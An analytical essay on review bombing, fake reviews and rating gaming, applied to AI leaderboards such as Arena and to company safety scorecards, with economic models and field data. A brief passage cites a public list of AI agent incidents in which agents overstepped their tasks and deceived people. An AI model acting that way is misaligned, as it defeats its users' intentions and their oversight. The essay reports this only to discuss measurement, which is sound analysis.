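# What review bombing and rating manipulation teach about public scorecards for AI developers

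## How public ratings of products, institutions and AI developers work

A public rating summarizes evidence about something as a grade, a score or a place in a ranking, for people who cannot examine it themselves. Shoppers read star averages, investors read credit ratings on bonds, and patients can look up hospital grades. Since 2023, AI models and the companies that build them have had public ratings too. A scorecard is a rating that combines several measures. Gaming a rating means raising the score without improving the quality it stands for, and sellers, borrowers and hospitals have gamed ratings for decades.

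Amazon sellers can raise a product's star average by buying reviews in private Facebook groups. A group member orders the product, posts a five-star review, and gets the full price back through PayPal. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into such groups and tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting there. Roughly 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers told buyers to find the product by searching for keywords, because a direct link might alert Amazon, and typically asked them to wait ten days before posting. Because the buyer had paid, Amazon listed the review as a verified purchase. The products' star averages rose, then fell back within two to four weeks.

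Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is also called LMArena. From the votes, the site computes a Bradley–Terry score for each model, and the gap between two models' scores gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for text on 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points, seven ahead of another Google model. On the usual scale, a seven-point lead means the leader should win about 51 of every 100 votes against the runner-up. Gemini 4 Carbon's own score rested on only 4,262 votes, with a margin of ten points either way, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

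### The five steps of a rating

Amazon's star ratings and Arena's rankings follow the same steps. Somebody chooses what to measure, collects evidence, combines it and publishes the result, and then readers act on it.

A poorly chosen measure can distort a ranking even when nobody cheats. Arena also ranks agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and one measure it uses is steerability, or how well a model takes correction. Until 30 September 2026, the steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Models therefore had more chances to pass if they made more mistakes, and they earned no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.

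The people or organizations that supply evidence for a rating may care about the result. Amazon relies on customers, Arena on volunteers, and ratings of companies often on the companies themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, asks each developer for a report on itself. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the index's team contacted agreed to send one, compared with 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The team gathered the information itself for six of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition.

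Combining users' preferences into one ranking loses information. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one imaginary population, 60% of users rank the models *a, b, c, d, e, f* and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In another, ten groups of equal size each have a different order, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. The two populations give identical results in every head-to-head contest, so the Bradley–Terry method produces the same ranking for both, with *a* first and *f* last. Everyone in the second population can find their favourite by trying the top three, but 40% of the first population would most like the model ranked last, and they couldn't learn this from the published ranking.

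Publishers of ratings also choose whether to show uncertainty. Arena lists a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range of places the model might really hold. News reports tend to leave it out. IT之家's headline said that a new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had entered the board in third place, and the article said it had pushed Meta's Muse Wonder out of that spot. Neon had 1,513 points, plus or minus nine, and Muse Wonder had 1,511, plus or minus six. The same article included a note that scores within the margin of error count as ties.

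Shoppers use ratings to decide what to buy, journalists use them in their reporting, and officials use them to decide whom to question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the largest audit of Arena's early years, that benchmarks steer research and funding, and that Arena in particular has had "enormous sway" over the press, the industry and universities.

### Why readers' reactions invite gaming

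The more readers trust a rating, the stronger the motive to manipulate it. A seller would have no reason to refund the price of a kettle in exchange for a five-star review if shoppers ignored reviews. Singh and colleagues cite the usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target is a little too strong, because raters often want their measure to become a target. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of letter grades for AI companies, exists to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A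 company under such pressure can improve what is being rated or work on the score, and it will be tempted to do whichever is easier, which depends largely on how the rating is designed.

A rating that has been gamed is still informative if it helps a reader tell better from worse. Suppose two kettles have honest averages of 4.4 and 3.9 stars. If both sellers buy enough reviews to add 0.3, the averages become 4.7 and 4.2, and a shopper who compares these inflated numbers still picks the better kettle. If only the seller of the worse kettle buys reviews, and adds 0.6, the shopper sees 4.4 against 4.5 and picks the worse one. So the amount of gaming matters less than who does it. He and colleagues consider the possibility that good sellers buy the most fake reviews, for instance to get a new product noticed, in which case the reviews could even add information. Their data are mostly evidence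 against this, since the share of one-star reviews rose after the buying stopped.

A rating can also be uninformative when nobody has manipulated it. The models in seventh to tenth place on Arena's board that November were within two points of one another, with margins of error of three to nine points, so their order gives almost no information about which is better.

### Four routes of gaming

Ratings can be gamed in four ways: submitting false or coordinated inputs, choosing what gets rated or disclosed, gaining undue influence over the rater, and improving the metric without improving what it is meant to measure. These affect the rating at different steps, so a defence against one may do nothing to stop another.

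**False or coordinated inputs** corrupt the evidence behind a rating. Some sellers buy five-star reviews by refunding customers who post them. In the study by He and colleagues, a review is fake only if the refund depends on five stars. This excludes products given away in exchange for an honest review, a practice Amazon has at times sponsored itself. Review bombing lowers ratings through a sudden wave of negative reviews, often over a grievance other than the product's quality, as happened to ChatGPT in March 2026. Voting can also be manipulated. Simulations in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggest that strategic voters could shift an Arena-style board of about 100,000 votes, though a board of millions would take more such voters.

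**Choosing what gets rated or disclosed** can inflate a score without any false statement. Singh and colleagues found that Meta was testing 27 private variants on Arena at once before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A developer in that position can publish only the best result, which is partly luck. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true score, or roughly ten points if the margin of error is ten points either way. That is more than the gap between first and second place on the November 2026 board. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, but the selection effect is statistical and does not depend on their motives.

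Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated 30 April 2026), still lets developers test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results in private. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, which should remove much of the luck from the score.

**Capture of the rater** occurs when those who pay the rater, supply its data or can punish it bias its judgement. Bond ratings are the classic worry, because under the issuer-pays arrangement the borrower pays the agency that rates its bond. The problem is milder for online shops, which may profit from fake praise if it sells goods, as He and colleagues note. In AI the nearest parallel is Arena, which makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and "model labs", according to its *FAQ*, so some of its customers are companies it ranks. This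 is a reason to look closely, not evidence that money has changed a score. Outsiders cast the votes, but Arena decides how often each model appears and which models to retire, and Singh and colleagues accuse it of favouring large developers in those decisions.

Staff also move between raters and companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized every score before then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

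**Work aimed at the metric** is the hardest to tell from honest improvement. Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture. When they raised it from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting, but whether it is depends on how far the gain carries over to questions people ask elsewhere. Training on Arena users' questions serves customers if those users ask what everybody asks; otherwise it raises the score and hardly changes the product. Arena also shares the conversations from private tests with developers, so testing many private variants can help a developer both to pick its best-scoring variant and to get more data for training.

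### Ratings of models and ratings of companies

AI ratings cover either a model, which is a piece of software, or the organisation that made it. Newspapers tend to confuse the two kinds of rating.

User-vote arenas rate AI models by the preferences of large numbers of users. The best known is Arena, which is run by a company of the same name. Its ranking counts only the votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. Developers use it to get feedback on unreleased models, and journalists and buyers use it to see quickly who is ahead.

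A test-based benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and every model takes the same test. University groups, independent institutes and developers all write benchmarks, and researchers use them to tell whether a new method beats an old one. ImageNet served this purpose for image recognition and GLUE for language. Benchmarks have no public vote to manipulate, but their tasks can leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory.

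Company ratings are fewer, and non-profits and universities produce most of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. Seven outside experts grade nine companies, and in July 2026 no company scored above a C+. The Index is intended for policymakers and the public, and it reaches them largely through the press. The institute lists *The New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature* among those that covered the previous edition.

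SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, rates AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will find and contain catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, with marks from 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere). Their intended readers are regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models.

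The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Its 100 indicators cover what a company discloses about how it builds its models and what happens once people use them. In 2025 the average score was 41. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says more openness would help academics, policymakers and consumers. Because the index measures disclosure, a company that is open about poor practices can still score high.

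### Ability, safety and conduct

Ratings can cover what an AI model can do, whether it behaves well, or how its maker conducts itself, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others. The AI Safety Index marked companies down for their growing military partnerships, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautioned that the lower marks reflected the panel's view of company policy and did not prove that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

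Ability is the easiest of the three to check against outcomes, because a program either runs or crashes and a sum is either right or wrong. Votes measure ability less directly because they record which answer people liked, so a wrong answer can win if it is pleasant.

Some data exist on AI models' safety outcomes, but they are patchy. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It has 44 cases so far, and in 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. A list like this cannot be used by itself to rank models or developers, because popular models have more chances to misbehave, and a developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them will seem worse than one that does not. Arena's Alignment Index, which began on 8 October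 2026, comes closer to measuring a failure rate, because it checks real agent sessions for failures such as unauthorised actions.

Staged tests supply some of the missing evidence about how AI models behave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from admitting uncertainty to accepting correction, using an AI grader that the researchers checked against human judges. Such tests give every model the same chances to fail, but they don't show whether a model behaves the same way outside the test, and nobody has a record of the most serious failures to compare.

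Ratings of company conduct are the hardest to check against outcomes. A credit agency eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and an auditor can compare a hospital's grade with its death rate. A safety framework is meant to prevent catastrophes, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether a company was careful or lucky. Raters therefore grade documents and promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that their criteria check whether a commitment is present without judging its quality. They also calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%. A company could in principle close much of that gap just by rewriting its framework.

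California's SB-53 may provide one kind of outcome against which to test a scorecard's grades. The law requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Enforcement would produce a public record of these violations, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

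## Models of when a gamed rating still carries information

If two kettle sellers buy the same amount of praise, their kettles keep the same order in the ratings. Economists have studied how general this is, and what happens when one seller is better at buying praise than another. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes rated parties that differ in natural level, η, and gaming ability, γ. The natural level is the score a party would get if it made no effort to raise it, and gaming ability determines how easily it can push the score up. A reader sees only the score and has to guess how much of it is η.

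### How stakes turn gaming ability into score

In a simple version of this theory, readers take the score at face value and each extra point is worth an amount s to the rated party. The letter stands for the stakes, such as sales or a regulator's goodwill. Raising the score from η to a costs (a − η)²/(2γ), so the first points are cheap, later ones cost more, and a high γ makes all of them cheaper. The rated party picks the a that maximises

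s·a − (a − η)²/(2γ).

It goes on gaming until one more point would cost as much as it brings in. At score a, another point costs (a − η)/γ, so the party stops where (a − η)/γ = s, which gives

a = η + sγ.

The inflation, sγ, doesn't depend on η. If every party has the same γ, gaming raises every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The rating loses information because companies differ in γ. Suppose company A has η = 3 and γ = 1, and company B has η = 2 and γ = 2. At stakes of 0.5, A scores 3.5 and B scores 3, so the better company leads. At stakes of 2, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so the worse company leads even though neither company has changed.

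With many companies, the same effect shows up in the spread of scores. If η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the scores is 1 + s², and quality accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of it. The last column below also assumes that both traits follow a bell curve.

| Stakes (s) | Share of score variance due to η | Chance that the higher-scored of two companies is really better |
|---|---|---|
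| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |

Higher stakes make the rating less informative because s multiplies γ but not η. Frankel and Kartik prove this under much more general assumptions. They also prove that showing scores to more people can make the scores less useful to those who already had them. A safety grade that is accurate while only a regulator sees it could become less accurate once newspapers print it.

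Gaming ability may also be correlated with quality. If the correlation is ρ, quality explains a share (1 + sρ)²/(1 + s² + 2sρ) of the variance in the score. When sρ is −1, the score contains no information about quality, and when sρ is below −1, a higher score indicates a worse company.

One might be able to estimate ρ from a large population of sellers, but the AI Safety Index grades only nine companies. Among nine, a correlation of at least 0.35 in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time. At stakes of 2, a correlation of 0.35 raises the share from 20% to 45%, and one of −0.35 lowers it to under 3%. Nobody knows whether ρ is positive or negative for AI companies. It may be positive because large companies can afford both safety researchers and people who write good documents, but companies with little to show have the most to gain from presentation, which could make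 it negative.

### Why a rater might ignore some of the evidence

Raters and readers can respond to gaming by trusting the score less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how much less they should trust it. A rater sees a score x and turns it into a verdict y, equal to βx plus a constant, that is meant to be as close as possible to η, the score the rated party would get without gaming. The rated party cares about the verdict, so it games in proportion to β. The score is then x = η + mβγ, where γ is the party's ability to game and m measures how easy or worthwhile gaming is in general.

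Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are unrelated and each have variance 1. A rater who calibrates on data from before anyone was gaming sets β = 1. Companies then start gaming, which makes the score less reliable, so the rater recalibrates and cuts β to 0.5. The lower β discourages gaming, so the next calibration gives 0.8. β eventually settles at about 0.68, where it is the best response to the data it produces.

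The rater does better still by lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59. Because 0.68 is already the best weight for the existing data, a slight cut barely reduces accuracy, while companies immediately game less and the data improve. With my figures, the average squared error falls from about 0.32 to 0.29, compared with 1 for a rater who ignores the score.

The gain is small here, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when the best companies are the least able to game the rating.

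The rater has to commit to the lower weight in advance. A weight of 0.59 reduces gaming, so anyone analysing the resulting data would conclude that the score deserves a weight of 0.74. A search engine or a large shop can keep the lower weight because it makes the rules for everyone. A bank in a competitive market can't, because it would lose business to banks that use the credit data it ignores. Journalists and investors who read an AI scorecard are more like the banks. The publisher can fix the weights, but it can't stop an investor from looking up the separate scores and weighting them differently.

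When a rating combines several measures, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to game. Their example is credit scores, which should give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to how much credit the borrower is using now, if the history is harder to manipulate. By the same logic, a scorecard for AI companies would give more weight to records held by outsiders than to the wording of a company's own policies.

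Penalising signs of gaming directly can backfire. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) is about AI search tools that write an answer and cite web pages, and about website owners who rewrite their pages to get cited. In the paper, a penalty on manipulation does more harm to good pages when quality and manipulation are more strongly correlated, because the penalty then also falls on quality.

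The case for underweighting depends on gaming being pure waste. In the example above, if the skill that goes into gaming makes up more than about 38% of what the rater wants to measure, the rater should instead commit to a higher β than repeated recalibration would settle on. A higher β can also be better if the rater wants to encourage effort. The AI Safety Index exists partly to put pressure on companies, so its publisher has a reason to keep the stakes high even though this makes the grades easier to distort.

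### When gaming adds information

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, a 2006 paper by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, models firms that post anonymous praise of their own products at a cost. The forum becomes more informative to shoppers if better firms post more of this praise, and less informative if worse firms do.

Manipulation can make a rating more informative if sellers of better products inflate their ratings more, because honest reviews are noisy. Suppose two kettles deserve 4.4 and 3.9 stars. If the better kettle's seller adds 0.4 and the other seller adds 0.1, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.8, and a few unrepresentative reviews are less likely to hide it.

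Better firms will buy more praise if one more fake review, after the cost of manipulation, is worth more to a good firm than to a bad one. In formal terms, the firm's net payoff is "supermodular" in quality and manipulation. This could be true of a kettle that buyers recommend to their friends, because each sale won by a fake review then leads to others. The evidence from Amazon mostly suggests the opposite, since one-star reviews rose after sellers stopped buying praise.

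The condition looks doubtful for safety grades. Shoppers find out whether a kettle works, but customers of an AI company rarely learn whether its safety practices were sound. A careful company therefore gets no extra repeat business that would make a good grade worth more to it than to a careless one.

Dellarocas also found that firms can end up in a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, every firm would be better off if manipulation were impossible, but a firm that abstains looks worse than it is because readers assume that all firms manipulate. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the resources firms waste on it.

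*Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) studies what happens when readers differ in how much they allow for gaming. Naive readers believe every review, while aware readers know that some are fake. If the average product deserves 0.5 out of 1 and a review gives 0.9, an aware reader who thinks there is an even chance that the review is fake would rate the product 0.7. A fake reviewer who always gave 1.0 would soon convince only naive readers, so fake reviewers spread their scores over a range to blend in with honest reviewers.

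Warning the public has mixed effects in Knapp's theory. As more readers become aware of fake reviews, fake reviewers write more moderate ones. These mislead the remaining naive readers less, but they are harder to tell from honest reviews, so readers who were already aware learn less. Honest reviewers who think strategically may even mark down an excellent product to avoid looking fake. Knapp assumes that fake reviewers don't know how good the product is, which is reasonable for strangers paid by refund. But an AI company that reports on its own safety work knows a great deal about it, and can choose which true facts to leave out.

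### Publishing the best of several ratings

In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's 2009 theory of rating shopping, published ratings can be inflated even when every agency is honest. A borrower gets imperfect estimates from several agencies and publishes the highest. With two equally noisy estimates, the higher one overstates the truth by an average of 0.56 standard errors, and with three by 0.85. Shopping gains the borrower nothing on a simple bond, because the agencies agree, but the overstatement grows as bonds become more complicated and the estimates spread out.

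Shopping for ratings therefore works like the ability to game them. If every borrower collects the same number of equally noisy ratings, all the published ratings rise together and the ranking is no worse than before. The ranking is distorted when some borrowers can afford to collect more ratings than others, or are harder to rate. Investors could subtract the inflation if they knew how many ratings a borrower had sought, so Skreta and Veldkamp have to assume that investors don't do this.

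The way a seller shops for ratings may also carry information about what is being rated. In a theory of loan markets by Figueroa, Leukhina and Ramírez (2019), banks know more than investors about their loans, and that knowledge affects how they buy ratings. This helps keep high ratings meaningful, though some conventional regulations weaken the effect. AI developers also know more about their models than outsiders do, but testing another variant costs a large developer little, so the number of variants it enters may reflect its budget more than its confidence in them.

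Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when no developer cherry-picks results, because the first-place model is more likely than the others to have scored above its true ability by chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving this inflation takes about four times as many test tasks, if the mix of models and tasks stays the same.

One remedy for shopping is to make each developer rank its own models before the results come in. If the developer ranks model A above model B, B's corrected score can't exceed A's, so entering many weak variants no longer gives it extra chances to win. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) also shows how a developer might cheat this rule. A developer with no hope of winning the overall board, but a chance of winning a separate board for open models with B, might rank B above A even if A is better, because an unlucky score for A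 would otherwise drag B's score down. The proposed fix is to override the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to order the models without it.

### Several tasks, and hidden weights

A company can also raise a score by moving effort away from things the rating leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory of this in 1991. A worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If an hour of work is equally tiring on every task, the worker will spend every hour on whichever task pays more. A stronger reward for the measured task then produces more of it and less of everything else, and an employer who also cares about the other tasks may do better to pay a flat wage.

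It is easy to measure whether an AI company has written a safety framework, but hard to measure how careful its internal testing is. The theory applies only if writing and testing compete for the same effort, though, and a company with billions of dollars to spend can hire a few more policy writers without cutting testers. The two are more likely to compete for scarcer resources, such as senior researchers' time or the weeks before a release.

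*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a theory of a similar problem in leaderboards that cover several abilities. Developers split their investment between abilities such as mathematics and coding, and a shared set of weights determines how much each ability is worth. Developers with similar technology end up with similar models, while those with different strengths can specialise. In one worked example, each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival at one ability and invests only in that ability. An ability with no weight attracts investment only if it improves as a by-product of something else.

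Hiding the weights is one way to spread effort more evenly. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer consider a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier, while the employer doesn't. A worker who is unsure how the employer will weight the tasks balances effort between them more than under a transparent contract. This is a hedge, so it depends on the worker disliking risk. A worker who cared only about the average payoff would still put all their effort into the easier task.

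The weights in a public scorecard are hard to keep secret. Companies can work them out by comparing several editions, and a publisher who won't explain a grade loses some credibility. Secrecy may not be the better policy anyway. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) distinguishes features that merely correlate with quality from features that cause it. Publishing the formula can reduce the weight on the merely correlated features. This pushes people to compete on the causal ones, which the better people can improve more easily. Publishing can therefore help the decision maker even if it doesn't reduce gaming. The benefit depends on the rater having causal features to measure, and there are few for company safety.

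### A leaderboard as a game between developers

In the theory of natural levels and gaming ability, each party games without regard to what its rivals do. Developers on a leaderboard watch one another closely, and *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models that rivalry. The benchmark's owner first announces how the test will work. Each developer then decides how much extra training to do specifically for that benchmark. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra training.

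Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. They assume that a more capable model scores higher for the same amount of extra training, that extra training has diminishing returns, and that catching up gets no easier for a weaker model at higher scores. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium ranks the models correctly and involves no extra training. The developer in last place gains nothing from training that doesn't lift it past the one above, so it does none. The developer above it then needs no extra training to keep its place, so it does none either, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking.

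There may be no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 100 more than second, and the runner-up can overtake for 10. If neither trains, the runner-up will spend the 10. The leader then spends a little to get back in front, and the race continues until one of them gives up. The winner would then rather have trained less, but doing so would give the loser a reason to come back. An equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is an endless race in which the leaderboard never settles, and that a stable but wrong ranking is less of a worry.

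How rewards vary with rank affects where the race happens. It happens at the top if only first place matters, and around tenth place if the top ten all get the same reward. If rewards fall gradually, nobody has much reason to fight over a single rank. Races are also more likely where scores are close, and Raman and colleagues find that the leading models' scores are getting closer together.

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's owner gives every model the same amount of extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before testing it. Because extra training has diminishing returns, every model has already made the easy gains by the time it is tested, and a developer who wants to overtake a competitor has to do more training for each further gain.

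One experiment measured the effect of tune-before-test by training five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Model size served as a stand-in for capability. Without tune-before-test, one model could overtake another with 18 steps of extra training, each using eight examples. After 3,000 steps of shared training, overtaking took 384,668 steps.

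The second figure could be far off because it extrapolates curves fitted to runs of at most 3,000 steps to about 128 times that length. The direction is more certain, since the measured curves flatten. Chen and colleagues also calculate that very little shared training might be enough to deter overtaking. If a higher rank were worth 1,000 steps of training to a developer, about four steps would be enough, although their formula holds only up to a constant factor.

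How a benchmark combines its tasks also affects how hard it is to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate that on a suite of 24 tasks, the typical model would have to train on 13 to rank first by simple average, and on 22 to rank first by average win rate against the other models.

Several of Chen and colleagues' assumptions fit the largest AI companies badly. They assume that developers know exactly how capable their rivals' models are, but real companies keep unreleased models secret. They also assume that scores have no noise and that each developer enters one model, so nobody can gain by entering many and keeping the luckiest. They acknowledge that noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors need further work, and that tune-before-test costs money and may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly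 it adapts.

Access may be the larger obstacle. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their strongest models, so a benchmark's owner could train those models only through a service the developer runs, if it offers one. The developer would then control part of its own test.

Company scorecards have no training step to equalise. The nearest equivalent would be to give every company the same well-written safety framework before grading, so that companies earned no marks for good drafting and were graded on what they did with the framework.

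## Field data on bought reviews and review bombing

Dellarocas showed that, in theory, bought praise can help shoppers if better sellers buy more of it. To learn which sellers actually buy it, He and colleagues recorded the purchases as they happened. On an average day between March and October 2020, they counted about 23 active Facebook groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them. For each product, research assistants noted when the seller first and last asked for reviews. The researchers then collected the product's Amazon reviews daily and its sales rank twice a week.

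The products averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw them, compared with 4.2 for the products beside them in search results, although earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4. Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon. Sales had usually been falling in the weeks before the seller turned to Facebook.

A calculation by He and colleagues suggests which sellers gain most from fake reviews. Take two products that sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. A fake review costs the seller the product plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. With a commission of 8%, the total is about $19 for the cheaply made product and $24 for the other. An ordinary sale earns $8 on the first and $3 on the second, so the fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales of the first but only after 8.1 of the second. If the extra $5 buys better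 quality, the seller of the worse product has the stronger reason to cheat. Gaming ability and quality are then negatively correlated, which in Frankel and Kartik's theory is the bad case for people reading the ratings. The calculation leaves out repeat customers, who would favour the better product, and the risk of punishment.

### Did the reviews cause the sales?

After a campaign began, reviews per week nearly doubled, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. But sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the rise in sales doesn't by itself show that the reviews worked.

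*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023), a dissertation that contains a later version of the Amazon study, reports that Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fake reviews, and 23% on comparison products. The median deletion came after 53 days and the average after more than 100, while half of the Facebook campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had usually benefited from a fake review before Amazon deleted it.

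In mid-March 2020, however, Amazon deleted reviews in bulk and without the usual delay. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers lost the reviews they had bought almost at once. Sherry He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a control group and compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. If fake reviews don't affect sales, sales should have changed by about the same amount in both groups.

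In the 2021 draft of the study, the sales rank of the products that kept their reviews improved by 0.375 on a logarithmic scale relative to the control group. A lower rank number means more sales, and theirs was about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% range of roughly 14% to 45%. The draft reports the same gap as 45.5%, which is how much higher the control group's rank numbers were.

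The weak point is the date, because most of the control products began their campaigns just as the pandemic was upending shopping. The analysis allows for shocks that hit all products in a given week, but it can't rule out one that hit these 74 harder. He and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the gap disappeared both times. That is evidence against a flaw in the method, but not against something peculiar to March 2020. The control products were also older and had more reviews to begin with, so the comparison depends on statistical matching. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

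### The case for good newcomers

The most sympathetic buyer of fake reviews is the maker of a good new product that nobody buys because nobody has reviewed it. Economists call this the cold-start problem. To look for such sellers, He and colleagues singled out products that had been on Amazon for at most four months and had at most eight reviews. Fake review campaigns increased sales of these products more than sales of established ones.

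Once sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell further for new products than for others. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign began, more than 20% of new reviews were one-star two months after it ended. Across the whole sample, the share of one-star reviews was 70% higher after the campaigns than before them. The comparison with the period before matters because the one-star share would rise from its level during a campaign anyway, once the paid five-star reviews stopped.

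The text of the complaints supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues trained a program to distinguish one-star reviews written after a campaign from earlier ones for the same products. The later reviews were more likely to contain words such as "broke", "return" and "waste money". But the version of the program whose word lists appear in the draft was right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the two kinds of complaint overlap a great deal.

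This is strong evidence against the claim that fake reviews mainly help good newcomers get noticed. Few of the sellers who bought reviews were new, and the new ones disappointed more customers. Some good newcomers may still be hidden in the averages. Some one-star reviewers may have bought a decent product and been annoyed only because its inflated rating led them to expect more, but they were still misled. Honest newcomers lose either way, because shoppers who have been fooled become warier of every unfamiliar product with a high rating.

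Amazon also didn't lower products in its search results when it deleted their fake reviews. A product that moved up the results during a campaign was still there two months after the campaign ended, even as Amazon deleted the reviews that had helped it rise. He et al. suggest adding this penalty, which could make buying fake reviews no longer profitable.

### Hotels and restaurants

Most researchers can't watch fake reviews being bought, so they check for odd ratings where cheating would be profitable. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 American hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone. A fake was therefore much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor.

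The two sites may attract different travellers, so simply comparing their averages would prove little. Mayzlin and her co-authors asked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had more reason to cheat. They expected small owners to cheat more, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but if the owner is caught, the scandal affects every hotel in the group. TripAdvisor once put a warning badge on an Irish hotel after an executive solicited positive reviews, and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

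| What the hotel or its neighbour was like | Difference between TripAdvisor and Expedia |
|---|---|
| Independent hotel, compared with a chain hotel | Share of five-star reviews 2.4 points higher |
| Hotel whose owner has several hotels | Share of five-star reviews 3.1 points lower |
| Independent hotel within half a kilometre, compared with no neighbour | Share of one- and two-star reviews 4.7 points higher |

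Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that, for a typical hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel owned by a large company. A hotel next door to an independent one with a small owner would have about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The method estimates only differences between kinds of hotel, so if every hotel posted ten fakes, it wouldn't detect them.

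TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which could explain the positive half of the result. The negative half is harder to explain by differences in taste, because TripAdvisor's users would have to be more inclined than Expedia's to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

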